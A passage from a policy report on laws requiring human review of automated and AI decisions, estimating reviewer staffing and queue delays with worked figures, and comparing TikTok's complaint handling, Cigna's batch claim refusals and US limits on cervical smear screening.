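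A third example demands far less of the reviewer. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout and the software rejects the application. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal. The draft does not require the reviewer to examine the underlying evidence, so the review is much quicker but can only catch malfunctions. If the software works as designed and the threshold excludes someone who would have repaid, the reviewer will confirm the mistake.

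A lender's reply to such a request has to state what kind of review took place, which factors the reviewer considered and why they confirmed or overrode the decision. The reasons must be specific to the evidence, so a form letter or a restatement of the software's general logic is not enough. The lender also has to keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the time of the review, the evidence available and a written justification.

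### Can a verification tool do the review?

None of the laws above lets a tool's approval replace a person's, but they differ in how much a tool may help the reviewer. Colorado is the strictest. Staney reports that under Colorado's adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in a review that an applicant has requested, so a lender could not have a second model check the refusal and tell the reviewer that it looks correct.

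How far this bar extends may depend on the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the term used in the August draft. In the act, the Colorado General Assembly excluded several things from ADMT, including databases, calculators, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also excluded tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. If the adopted bar still uses the term ADMT, a reviewer could arguably have software condense a forty-page file into one page. If the software ended its summary with "likely to default", it would no longer be solely summarising.

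The same exclusion keeps many drafting and summarising tools outside the act, but they can still do harm. A summary that omits the tenant's proof that they were cleared could determine the outcome of the case as surely as a bad score.

Colorado may allow software to handle most of the reconsideration when an applicant corrects wrong data. In the August draft, reconsideration after a correction means repeating the decision-making process with the right data. If the original process was automatic, the repeat presumably can be too. An automatic repeat costs very little per case, so a lender has good reason to find out whether an applicant disputes the data or the judgment.

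A verification tool can also run before the original decision, but this may make Colorado's presumption harder to rebut. If a loan officer sees that the tool has marked a score as "reliable", that mark is arguably another classification that the rules presume to be influential, and it would hardly count as information independent of the software. A tool that retrieves the applicant's payslips for the officer to read would be much safer.

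California's three conditions do not rule out such tools, but the reviewer must do their own analysis. The GDPR is similar. A second model's opinion is not human intervention, and if staff routinely follow it, a court could apply the Schufa reasoning to that model as well.

The AI Act leaves more room for software in human oversight. Its recitals call for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene. A tool that picks the 50 most unusual of an hour's 5,000 scores for an overseer to examine fits this description. Article 6 also exempts some systems from the high-risk rules even if Annex III lists their use. The exemption covers systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, improve work a person has already completed, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided these last systems don't replace or influence the earlier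 human assessment without proper human review. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A tool that converts applicants' documents into a standard format could therefore qualify, but one that double-checks their creditworthiness almost certainly could not, because it would be profiling them.

Laws that require review of each output don't exempt software because it only writes drafts, since the draft is what the person has to check. California's SB 524, for example, exists because software drafts police reports. A tool could compare the draft with the officer's body-camera recording and highlight every mismatch, but the officer would still have to review the whole report and sign it. Hospitals could use software to find doubtful sentences in a machine translation, but a qualified translator would have to review the rest too.

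The table assumes that a tool is permissible where a law doesn't forbid it.

| Law or rule | How a tool can help | What a person must still do | Does it cover tools that only draft or summarise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Pick out unusual outputs and alert the overseer | Oversee the system, with power to reverse outputs or stop it | Often not, unless they profile people |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Display the two faces side by side | Two people separately confirm the match | No |
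| GDPR, Article 22 | Assemble the applicant's file | Consider all the relevant data and decide | Rarely, unless staff follow their conclusions |
| California privacy rules | Assemble the applicant's file | Analyse the output with other information | No, if a person makes the decision |
| Colorado, original decision | Retrieve evidence for the decision-maker | Review substantial independent information, to rebut the presumption | No, if they do nothing else |
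| Colorado, requested review | Retrieve records, do sums, perhaps summarise | Reconsider the decision without AI assistance | No, if they do nothing else |
| California SB 947 | Gather personnel records | Verify the grounds for discipline or dismissal | Unclear if a manager relies on the summary |
| 45 CFR 92.201 | Highlight doubtful sentences | A qualified translator reviews the translation | Yes, for critical or complex text |
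| California SB 1120 | Assemble medical records and, probably, approve care | A competent clinician decides on any denial, delay or change | Not if the clinician makes the decision |
| Texas SB 1188 | Highlight discrepancies in the record | The practitioner reviews every record | Yes, in diagnostic use |
| Illinois therapy law | Highlight conflicts with the client's notes | The therapist reviews and approves the recommendation or plan | Yes, if they draft treatment plans |
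| California SB 524 | Compare the report with recordings | The officer reviews and signs the report | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50(4), and California AB 3030 | Check names, figures and doses | An editor or health care provider reviews the text, if it is to go out unlabelled | Yes, if they generate the text |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Check citations and calculations | A qualified professional reviews the output | Yes, for advice in the listed fields |

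### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Business groups objected first to the timetable. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents lenders, warned that companies might have two months or less between the final requirements and their effective date. In that time they would have to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to the primary evidence and set up record-keeping. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines.

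The attorney general replied by promising to focus on egregious violations at first. Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind the office later and that nobody has defined "egregious". Companies have other protection. Staney notes that they will get 60 days to correct a violation, and the court order in xAI's case gives them an unspecified amount of extra time.

Crenshaw also complains that the department published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. This seems fair, since the cost depends heavily on how many people ask for review. SIFMA, which represents securities firms, and CCIA, which represents technology companies, also objected to the burden, the volume of work and the level of detail in the rules.

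Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws. Lenders already have to send notices under federal credit law when they refuse someone. The August draft lets a lender use such a notice for Colorado's purposes if it adds the state's extra information and goes out within 30 days. AFSA answers that even this requires new text, changes to lending systems, coordination with other companies and staff training. These are mostly one-off costs that would be much the same for a lender with 50 applications an hour as for one with 5,000, whereas human review is an ongoing cost.

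Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October.

In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student outside these groups, proposes that companies record what reviewers actually considered, which would help distinguish a review from a signature. The August draft required a time stamp, a written justification, and a record of the evidence *available* to the reviewer. A lender could meet the last requirement by listing twelve documents that the reviewer never opened. The justification makes this harder to hide, but a software log of which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence and would take none of the reviewer's time. Business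 groups are unlikely to welcome such logging, since AFSA already counts tracking and documentation among the burdens.

The presumption that a score mattered if someone saw it survived the Chamber's objections.

### Does "commercially reasonable" solve the volume problem?

Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit would solve the volume problem if it let lenders refuse reviews just because they received too many requests, but applicants would then lose their protection where automated decisions are most common.

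PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules spell out when companies can decline a request. The August draft listed seven factors for companies to weigh together, with none decisive on its own:

- the type of review required
- the size of the harm
- whether the harm is reversible
- the value of reviewing the available evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
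- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

On these factors, high volume alone is a poor excuse for not reviewing decisions. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more review, should be about the same for the thousandth review of the day as for the first. A lender with 120,000 applications a day is also likely to be large, so its size and capacity count against it. Low stakes are a better excuse, since refusing to review a rejected store card application does limited harm when the shopper can pay another way or apply elsewhere.

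The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when a refusal causes a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as when a tenant loses a home. The company can rebut this presumption only by showing that review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. Protection is much weaker for all other refusals, but the company must still prove with specific evidence that review would be unreasonable. Most refusals of personal loans would probably fall outside the presumption, since they are serious but rarely irreversible.

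A company could abuse the last factor most easily. Suppose the lender employs three reviewers, receives 300 requests for human review a day and turns most of them down because no qualified reviewer is available. The shortage would be real, but the lender would have created it. The draft did not specify how many reviewers a company should employ. A regulator could treat the shortage as the lender's staffing decision or accept it as a valid reason, and rejected applicants cannot sue under the act to settle the question.

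The act requires review "to the extent" that it is commercially reasonable, and this wording may matter more than outright refusals to review. It can limit how thorough a review is as well as whether one takes place, and the store-card example shows how brief a review can be and still comply. In low-stakes cases, a lender may be able to satisfy the draft affordably by answering every request with a five-minute check for malfunctions. That check will mostly help applicants who can point to a visible error. If an applicant's score is wrong for reasons that are hard to find in the model, a human reviewer will still confirm the refusal, promptly and with a specific response.

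The adopted rules also increase the number of decisions that can lead to a request for review. PYMNTS reports that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so a lender has to plan for automated decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications. A borrower whose debt the software sends to collections has more reason to request a review than a shopper denied a store card.

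## How many reviewers would be needed, and how long would users wait?

The illustrative product would need about 1,000 reviewers if the law required a person to read every output before release. By the same calculation, it might need 51 if the law required review only when an applicant contests a refusal.

### Reading every output

The workload is the number of outputs that arrive for review each hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. If 5,000 outputs arrive each hour and each review takes two minutes, every hour brings about 167 hours of work, so about 167 people must be reviewing at any moment.

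The company needs more than 167 reviewers on duty, because outputs arrive irregularly and reviewers need short pauses between them. The number needed is the workload of 167 divided by the share of time that reviewers spend reading, so if they read 85% of the time, the company needs 196. These places must be filled day and night, 168 hours a week, while one employee works perhaps 33 hours a week after holidays, sickness and training. Each place therefore takes about five employees, and 196 places take about 1,000.

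The assumptions that reviewers are busy 85% of the time and work 33 hours a week do not affect the total heavily. If they were busy 90% of the time and worked 36 hours a week, the company would still need about 860 reviewers. The reading time matters much more, since doubling it doubles the staff.

### How long does a review take?

Doctors typically take one to three minutes to check a short AI-written text. At a large Dutch hospital, GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages, and physicians had to review each draft before sending it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 919 replies, which were about 54 words long. When physicians kept a substantial part of the draft, they spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began to edit, and 153 seconds in total. Physicians who started from a blank page took 157 seconds,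 so the draft saved almost no time. Median times ranged from under two minutes in neurology to over five in gynaecology.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a larger study of 10,679 replies in primary care, where access to AI drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. Doctors in an orthopaedic office did save time, taking 55 seconds on average to edit AI-written notes compared with 81 seconds to write their own, according to *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*. They were documenting their own patients' visits, though, whereas a reviewer in a central team starts each file with no prior knowledge of the case.

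Some image reviews are faster. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) measured how long German radiologists spent on each examination. The median was 16 seconds for examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those it had not classified, and 99 seconds for those it had rated highly suspicious. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, readers with AI assistance averaged 50 to 70 seconds per mammogram, depending on their experience.

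To calculate how many reviewers to hire, a company needs the mean review time, which can be much longer than the median. The German radiologists' median for examinations tagged as normal was 16 seconds, but their mean was 39 seconds because a few examinations took far longer than most. A company that used the median would hire fewer than half the reviewers it needed.

Reviews that require independent judgment probably take longer still. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, assumes that a physician takes five minutes to confirm an AI's recommendation and ten to diagnose without it. The table applies a range of review times to the product's 5,000 outputs an hour.

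| Mean time per output | Reading at once | On duty at 85% busy | Employed | A comparable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14 | 16 | 83 | None of the above |
| 30 seconds | 42 | 49 | 250 | Eisemann and colleagues: median for unclassified mammograms |
| 1 minute | 83 | 98 | 500 | *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*: mean for editing notes |
| 2 minutes | 167 | 196 | 1,000 | Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues: median for the shortest replies |
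| 5 minutes | 417 | 490 | 2,500 | Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues: median for gynaecology replies |
| 10 minutes | 833 | 980 | 5,000 | Xiao: assumption for independent diagnosis |

A company would need only 83 employees if each review took ten seconds. But ten seconds is shorter than any of the measured times, and would be hard to reconcile with California's condition that a reviewer analyse the output alongside other relevant information.

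### How long would users wait?

With 10,000 reviewers there would be no queue, but each answer would still arrive about two minutes late because a reviewer has to read it first. Hiring more people would not shorten that delay. Several reviewers could split a long report between them, but a three-sentence answer is too short to divide.

Users wait longer if every reviewer is busy when their output arrives. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic, gives the probability of this:

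$$P_{\text{wait}}=\frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of reviewers on duty, $a$ is the workload (167 in the example), and $\rho=a/c$ is the share of time that reviewers are busy. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so $3!=3\times2\times1$. The sum adds up $a^k/k!$ for every whole number $k$ from 0 to $c-1$. The mean time in the queue, counting outputs that don't wait at all, is

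$$W_q=\frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu-\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of outputs arriving per hour and $\mu$ is the number that one reviewer can finish per hour, which is 30 at two minutes each. The denominator is therefore the team's spare capacity. The user's total delay is $W_q$ plus the reading time, $1/\mu$. Both formulas require $\rho$ to be below 1. Otherwise outputs arrive at least as fast as the team can clear them, and the queue grows without limit.

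| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Chance of waiting | Mean queue | Mean total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 100% | 100%, eventually | Grows by 20 outputs an hour | Keeps growing |
| 167 | 99.8% | 97% | 5.8 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| 170 | 98% | 72% | 26 seconds | 2 minutes 26 seconds |
| 196 | 85% | 2% | Under 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes |

Four extra reviewers keep the queue from growing indefinitely and hold the wait to 26 seconds. A large team can absorb irregular arrivals because someone is nearly always about to finish. The other 26 reviewers barely shorten the wait, but without them each reviewer would have to read for about 59 minutes of every hour.

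### Holding one output in a hundred

Suppose software holds 1% of outputs, or 50 an hour, for a two-minute check and releases the rest at once. The work that remains would keep 1.67 reviewers constantly busy. Two reviewers could just about manage, but held outputs would queue for 4.5 minutes on average. With three reviewers, the average falls to about 27 seconds, although the 30% of held outputs that have to queue wait 90 seconds on average. A fourth reviewer would cut the overall average to five seconds. Keeping three reviewers on duty takes about 15 employees, and a held answer reaches the user after roughly two and a half minutes on average.

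Small teams need proportionally more spare capacity. These three reviewers are busy only 56% of the time, yet their queue is about as long as the queue for the team of 170 that is busy 98% of the time.

They are also easier to overwhelm. Three people can review at most 90 outputs an hour, or 1.8% of the traffic, so if the software starts holding 2%, the queue keeps growing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by tolerating more errors when reviewers are scarce, so that it sends them fewer cases. Users avoid a long queue, but more doubtful outputs go out unchecked when fewer reviewers are on shift.

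Real queues are often worse than Erlang C predicts. The formula assumes that arrivals are random around a steady average and that review times follow a particular pattern of many short reviews and a few long ones. *Telephone Call Centers*, a research survey by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes traditional models of this type as valuable but limited.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows how uneven review times lengthen a queue. Its model treats the whole team as a single server, and the mean wait is proportional to $(1+v)/2$, where $v$ is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. Erlang C assumes that $v$ is 1. If nine reviews in ten take one minute and the tenth takes eleven, the mean is still two minutes, but $v$ is 2.25 and the wait is 63% longer. A common approximation applies the same factor to larger teams, which would raise the mean wait with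 the three reviewers from 27 seconds to about 44.

Peaks in traffic can cause longer waits. If traffic doubles for one evening hour, the 196 reviewers who read every output can clear at most 5,880 of the 10,000 that arrive. The backlog takes almost five hours to clear after traffic returns to normal, and the longest wait is about 40 minutes.

A company also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is free in time. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) applies Erlang C, a formula for waiting times in queues, to human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. In one example, software suspends every purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager rules on it, and refuses the order if no ruling comes within ten minutes. Besanson argues that oversight is ineffective if the average wait in the queue is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. This test is generous because it leaves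 out the time the manager needs to read the order. If the software approved unanswered orders instead, orders would go through without human review whenever the managers were overloaded.

### Reviewing only what applicants contest

Suppose 20% of the applicant-scoring version's outputs lead to refusals, and 2% of the people refused ask for a review that takes 30 minutes. There would be 1,000 refusals and 20 review requests an hour. Handling these requests would take 1,680 hours of work a week, or about 51 employees.

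Colorado allows 45 days for a review, so these employees can work office hours and leave overnight requests until morning. The company needs little spare capacity, since there is nearly always another file waiting. If the employees were still busy only 85% of the time, it would need 60 of them.

Long deadlines can also hide a staff shortage. If the team can handle only 90% of requests, the backlog grows by about 340 a week, but it would take more than a year for new requests to start missing the 45-day deadline. By then the company would have almost 20,000 requests waiting and would need far more than the missing 10% of staff to catch up.

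The 2% is a guess, and the number of reviewers depends heavily on it. If 10% of refused applicants asked for a review, the company would need about 255 reviewers, and if all of them asked, it would need more than 2,500. Each requested review takes fifteen times as long as a two-minute reading, so review on request needs fewer staff than reading every output only if less than about 39% of refused applicants ask.

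### What if outputs grow faster than reviewers?

Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that human review becomes nominal once outputs persistently exceed reviewers' capacity. Naito's premises are that legal liability stays with people and companies, that people can check only so much in an hour, and that commercial pressure pushes AI output beyond that limit. Reviewers then keep approving outputs without properly checking them, which is hard to notice from outside because nobody counts the errors they miss. Naito concludes that the only remedy is to limit outputs to what reviewers can handle.

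More accurate AI would not necessarily help, because volume may grow faster than the error rate falls. Naito imagines a drug regulator that receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves 0.1% of them, which is one harmful drug. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year.

A later paper, *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), states the limit as $V\times L\le C$, where $V$ is the number of outputs that need review, $L$ is the time one proper review takes, and $C$ is the reviewing time available. If the illustrative product had only 100 reviewers on duty, busy 85% of the time, it would have 85 hours of reading time each hour for 167 hours of work. The reviewers could read half the outputs for two minutes each, or all of them for about one minute each.

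Hiring may not solve this for long. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial team. At 30% growth a year, a doubled team would keep up for only 2.6 years. The company that needs 1,000 reviewers today would need about 2,200 in three years and 13,800 in ten. Review on request needs only 51 reviewers today, but at the same growth rate it would need 1,000 in about 11 years.

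### Do Naito's assumptions hold?

The assumption that review capacity grows slowly fits a patent office better than a software company, because a patent office can't easily turn applicants away or double its staff. A software company can limit queries per account, or hire in step with its traffic if each query earns enough to pay for its review. Naito accepts that hiring would work if capacity grew at the same percentage rate as the workload, but doubts that the number of trained reviewers could grow that quickly. When police officers or therapists review their own drafts, though, each new user is also a new reviewer.

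Naito's argument also applies only where errors can cause severe harm, no mechanical test can establish correctness, people are accountable, and anyone can submit work. Job applications largely fit these conditions, since AI makes it easy for one person to apply for hundreds of jobs. Patent applications have already surged in Japan, where the patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Loan applications seem less likely to multiply, because people rarely want many loans.

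It is less certain that overloaded reviewers will stop checking properly. They could keep spending two minutes on each output and let a backlog build, which everyone would see under prior review. But Bartolucci and Vivo find that when a queue builds up in their model, reviewers who want to minimise total costs check fewer low-risk outputs and spend less time on the rest. This can create more work, because missed errors may return to the same team as complaints. If 1% of the product's outputs came back and each took 30 minutes to fix, they would add 25 hours of work every hour, or 15% of the original workload.

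Evidence from patent offices supports a gradual decline in review quality more than a sudden collapse. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions left them with less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for a similar decline, in which repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. This can begin long before any visible failure, so a company can't assume from a lack of failures that its reviewers are coping.

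Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and has no direct evidence that each review will take longer over time. In a simulation that assumes volume grows by 10% to 27% a year and review time per item by 10% to 40%, adding reviewing capacity typically fails in year five. Adding limits on submissions, and extra hurdles for unusually long or complex ones, typically delays failure by three years. If review time does not grow, limits on submissions are enough to keep the workload within capacity for all 30 simulated years.

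Naito also underrates steady improvement in the AI by treating better tools as a one-off gain that growth soon cancels out. If the tools improve every year, a company may be able to send a smaller share of outputs to people each year. With traffic growing by 30% a year, the workload stays constant if that share falls by 23% a year, for example from 1% of outputs to 0.77% and then 0.59%. A company can do this only where the law lets it choose which outputs people check.

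## What has happened where people already check machine decisions in bulk?

Some industries already have people check machine decisions at volumes close to the illustrative product's. EU law requires social media platforms to involve staff when users complain about moderation. Many US states require a doctor to review a health claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. US laboratories screen cervical smears, often with a machine's help, and are the only one of these three groups with a legal limit on how fast people work, set as a maximum number of slides one person may examine in a day.

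### Complaints about removed posts

In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, or roughly 24,000 an hour. Automated systems took down 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets platforms remove content without human review but requires human involvement once a user complains. Article 20 lets users contest a decision within the platform for free, and Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. A 2024 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that this wording lets staff supervise without examining every complaint. On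 that reading, Article 20(6) requires something closer to live supervision than to human review of each case.

TikTok received about 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. That is nearly 3,500 an hour. In the same period it took 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative, according to company figures that Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. That is about six complaints for every hundred actions, though the ratio is rough because users can also complain about other decisions, such as a refusal to remove a post they reported.

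If each review took two minutes and moderators were busy 85% of the time, TikTok would need about 11,700 people to review every action but only 700 to review every complaint. It had about 3,670 moderators at the time, so they could have reviewed every complaint, though they also had posts to moderate. How long they spent on each complaint is unclear. The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025) reports that TikTok decided appeals in less than two hours, but that is how long users waited, and a moderator may have looked for only a few seconds.

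TikTok fully or partly reversed its decision in 46.2% of these complaints. Maynard calculates 39.1% across all the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, or 17.7 million reversals out of 45.3 million complaints. Over a longer period, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a rate of 30%. Complaints clearly lead to reversals, but these rates don't prove that people reviewed them. A platform could also reverse many decisions by running a slower, more accurate model on the contested posts.

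TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in that half-year were correct, according to Social Media Today. An error rate of 2.4% across its 258.7 million actions would mean about 6.2 million errors, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints alone. The accuracy figure may cover only some kinds of action, and the reversals include partial ones and perhaps some decisions that people made.

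Other platforms' figures have similar problems. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported a hit rate (recall) of 0.15% for users' content, which would mean its software misses nearly everything it should catch. X labelled almost all its decisions as non-automated even though it made them almost instantly. A legal duty to publish error rates is of limited use if nobody checks the calculations.

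Users who lose a complaint can take it to an independent dispute body. Few do, and in the second half of 2025 there was one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The dispute bodies decided 7,770 cases and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. The Commission's figure for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 was 52%. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that one dispute body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with platforms in more than 1,700 cases. People with strong cases are probably more likely to persist, so the error rate among all rejected complaints should be lower. Even so, the platforms' own reviews left many errors in place.

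A platform can also reduce its workload by discouraging complaints. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions across all the large platforms for repeatedly making "manifestly unfounded" complaints. It reversed its decision in only 9.6% of the complaints it received. Its original decisions may have been better than TikTok's, but a platform that wrongly rejected complaints and then suspended persistent complainers would produce similar figures. The Commission has separately preliminarily found that Meta doesn't give users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

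Review on request suits moderation because people usually notice when their video disappears, and the platform can put it back. Someone who gets a plausible but wrong answer from the general-question version may never notice the error. The applicant-scoring version is closer to moderation because applicants know when they have been refused, though few can tell whether the score was wrong.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

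In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused certain claims. Its PxDx software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment, and marked the claim for refusal if it wasn't. A company doctor then signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

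Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, it would have taken 10,000 hours, enough to occupy 36 doctors full time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

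The quick sign-off also increased the number of refusals. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. It was therefore cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills than to examine them, until the quick sign-off cut the cost of a refusal to almost nothing. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

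Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. That reason made little sense, but it was specific to his records, which shows that a person had looked at his case. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

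Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court. Cigna has also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

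The courts have not settled the dispute. Patients filed a class action in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they argue that Cigna refused benefits based on an algorithm rather than a physician's individual decision about medical necessity. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Patients can struggle to find out whether software was involved in a refusal.

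Two plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed timetable, the parties would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and an earlier order sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. California's SB 1120 now requires a clinician to consider the patient's own history before refusing care as medically unnecessary, but it came too late to apply to these claims.

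Cigna is an imperfect comparison for an AI product, because PxDx was a fixed list that anyone with access could read. A reviewer could have checked whether the list made sense for a given patient. Cigna also saved money on each refusal, whereas a company that answers general questions gains nothing from a wrong answer except the money it saved by skipping the review. A lender has mixed incentives, since it loses business when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

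### A legal limit on smear slides

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a laboratory examines a sample of cells from the cervix under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Most slides are normal, so the screener has to stay alert for a few abnormal cells among thousands of ordinary ones. A reviewer of the illustrative product's outputs, 98% of which are correct, would face a similar problem.

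The US rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must lower the limit proportionally for anyone who examines slides for less than eight hours. Screeners therefore have at least 4.8 minutes per slide on average. Congress called for limits in 1988, after newspapers reported on laboratories that missed cancers while paying screeners by the slide. The limits appear to have been meant to give screeners enough time to examine slides accurately, as Gill (2012) told a federal advisory committee in *Automated Cytology Workload*.

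The 100-slide limit is a maximum, and the rule forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. To do this, the supervisor compares their own findings with the screener's and uses the results of a second check, in which a qualified person re-examines at least 10% of the slides that screeners called negative. The re-examined slides count towards that person's own daily limit, so a laboratory can't fit them in by overloading its senior staff.

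A 10% sample leaves about nine in ten individual errors undetected. Suppose a screener calls 80 slides negative a day and 0.5% of those are actually abnormal (both figures are invented). The second reader examines eight of the 80 and will find a missed abnormality about once every 25 working days. The sample is more useful for identifying a screener who misses far more than colleagues do, though even that takes months.

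Screening machines select the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, so the screener may not have to examine all of it. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the Food and Drug Administration set a maximum of 200 slides a day for the first such device in 2003, and 170 for a competitor about five years later. In 2010 the agency that enforces the laboratory rules clarified that a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, as one if the screener examines the whole slide without the machine, and as one and a half if the screener does both.

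A screener who never needed to look beyond the selected areas could therefore examine 200 slides a day, averaging 2.4 minutes each. If one slide in five also needed a full examination, the average slide would count as 0.7 of a slide and the limit would be about 140. The law sets a higher limit because the machine saves time, but the limit falls as the machine finds more slides that need a closer look.

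Some experts think the limits are too high. Gill wrote that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone wouldn't be enough. New York State's public health laboratory has proposed a maximum of 80 gynecologic slides a day, or six minutes each (Wadsworth Center, 2026). Screeners' representatives have asked for flexibility. Roberson (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening and much of the other technology screeners use.

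If a law applied the 100-slide limit to the illustrative product, its 120,000 daily outputs would require 1,200 full shifts a day, or about 2,000 employees. If each output counted as half a slide because a verification tool had highlighted the doubtful parts, both numbers would halve. But a fixed limit makes more sense for slides, which are much alike, than for AI outputs, which range from a one-line definition to a long legal analysis. Patients can also wait days for a smear result, while software users expect an answer at once. Laboratories can compare some smears with later tissue samples to learn whether the screener was right, but a company that answers general questions seldom finds out whether its reviewers were.

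### Limits, records and incentives

| | TikTok complaints in the EU | Cigna's PxDx refusals | US cervical smears |
|---|---|---|---|
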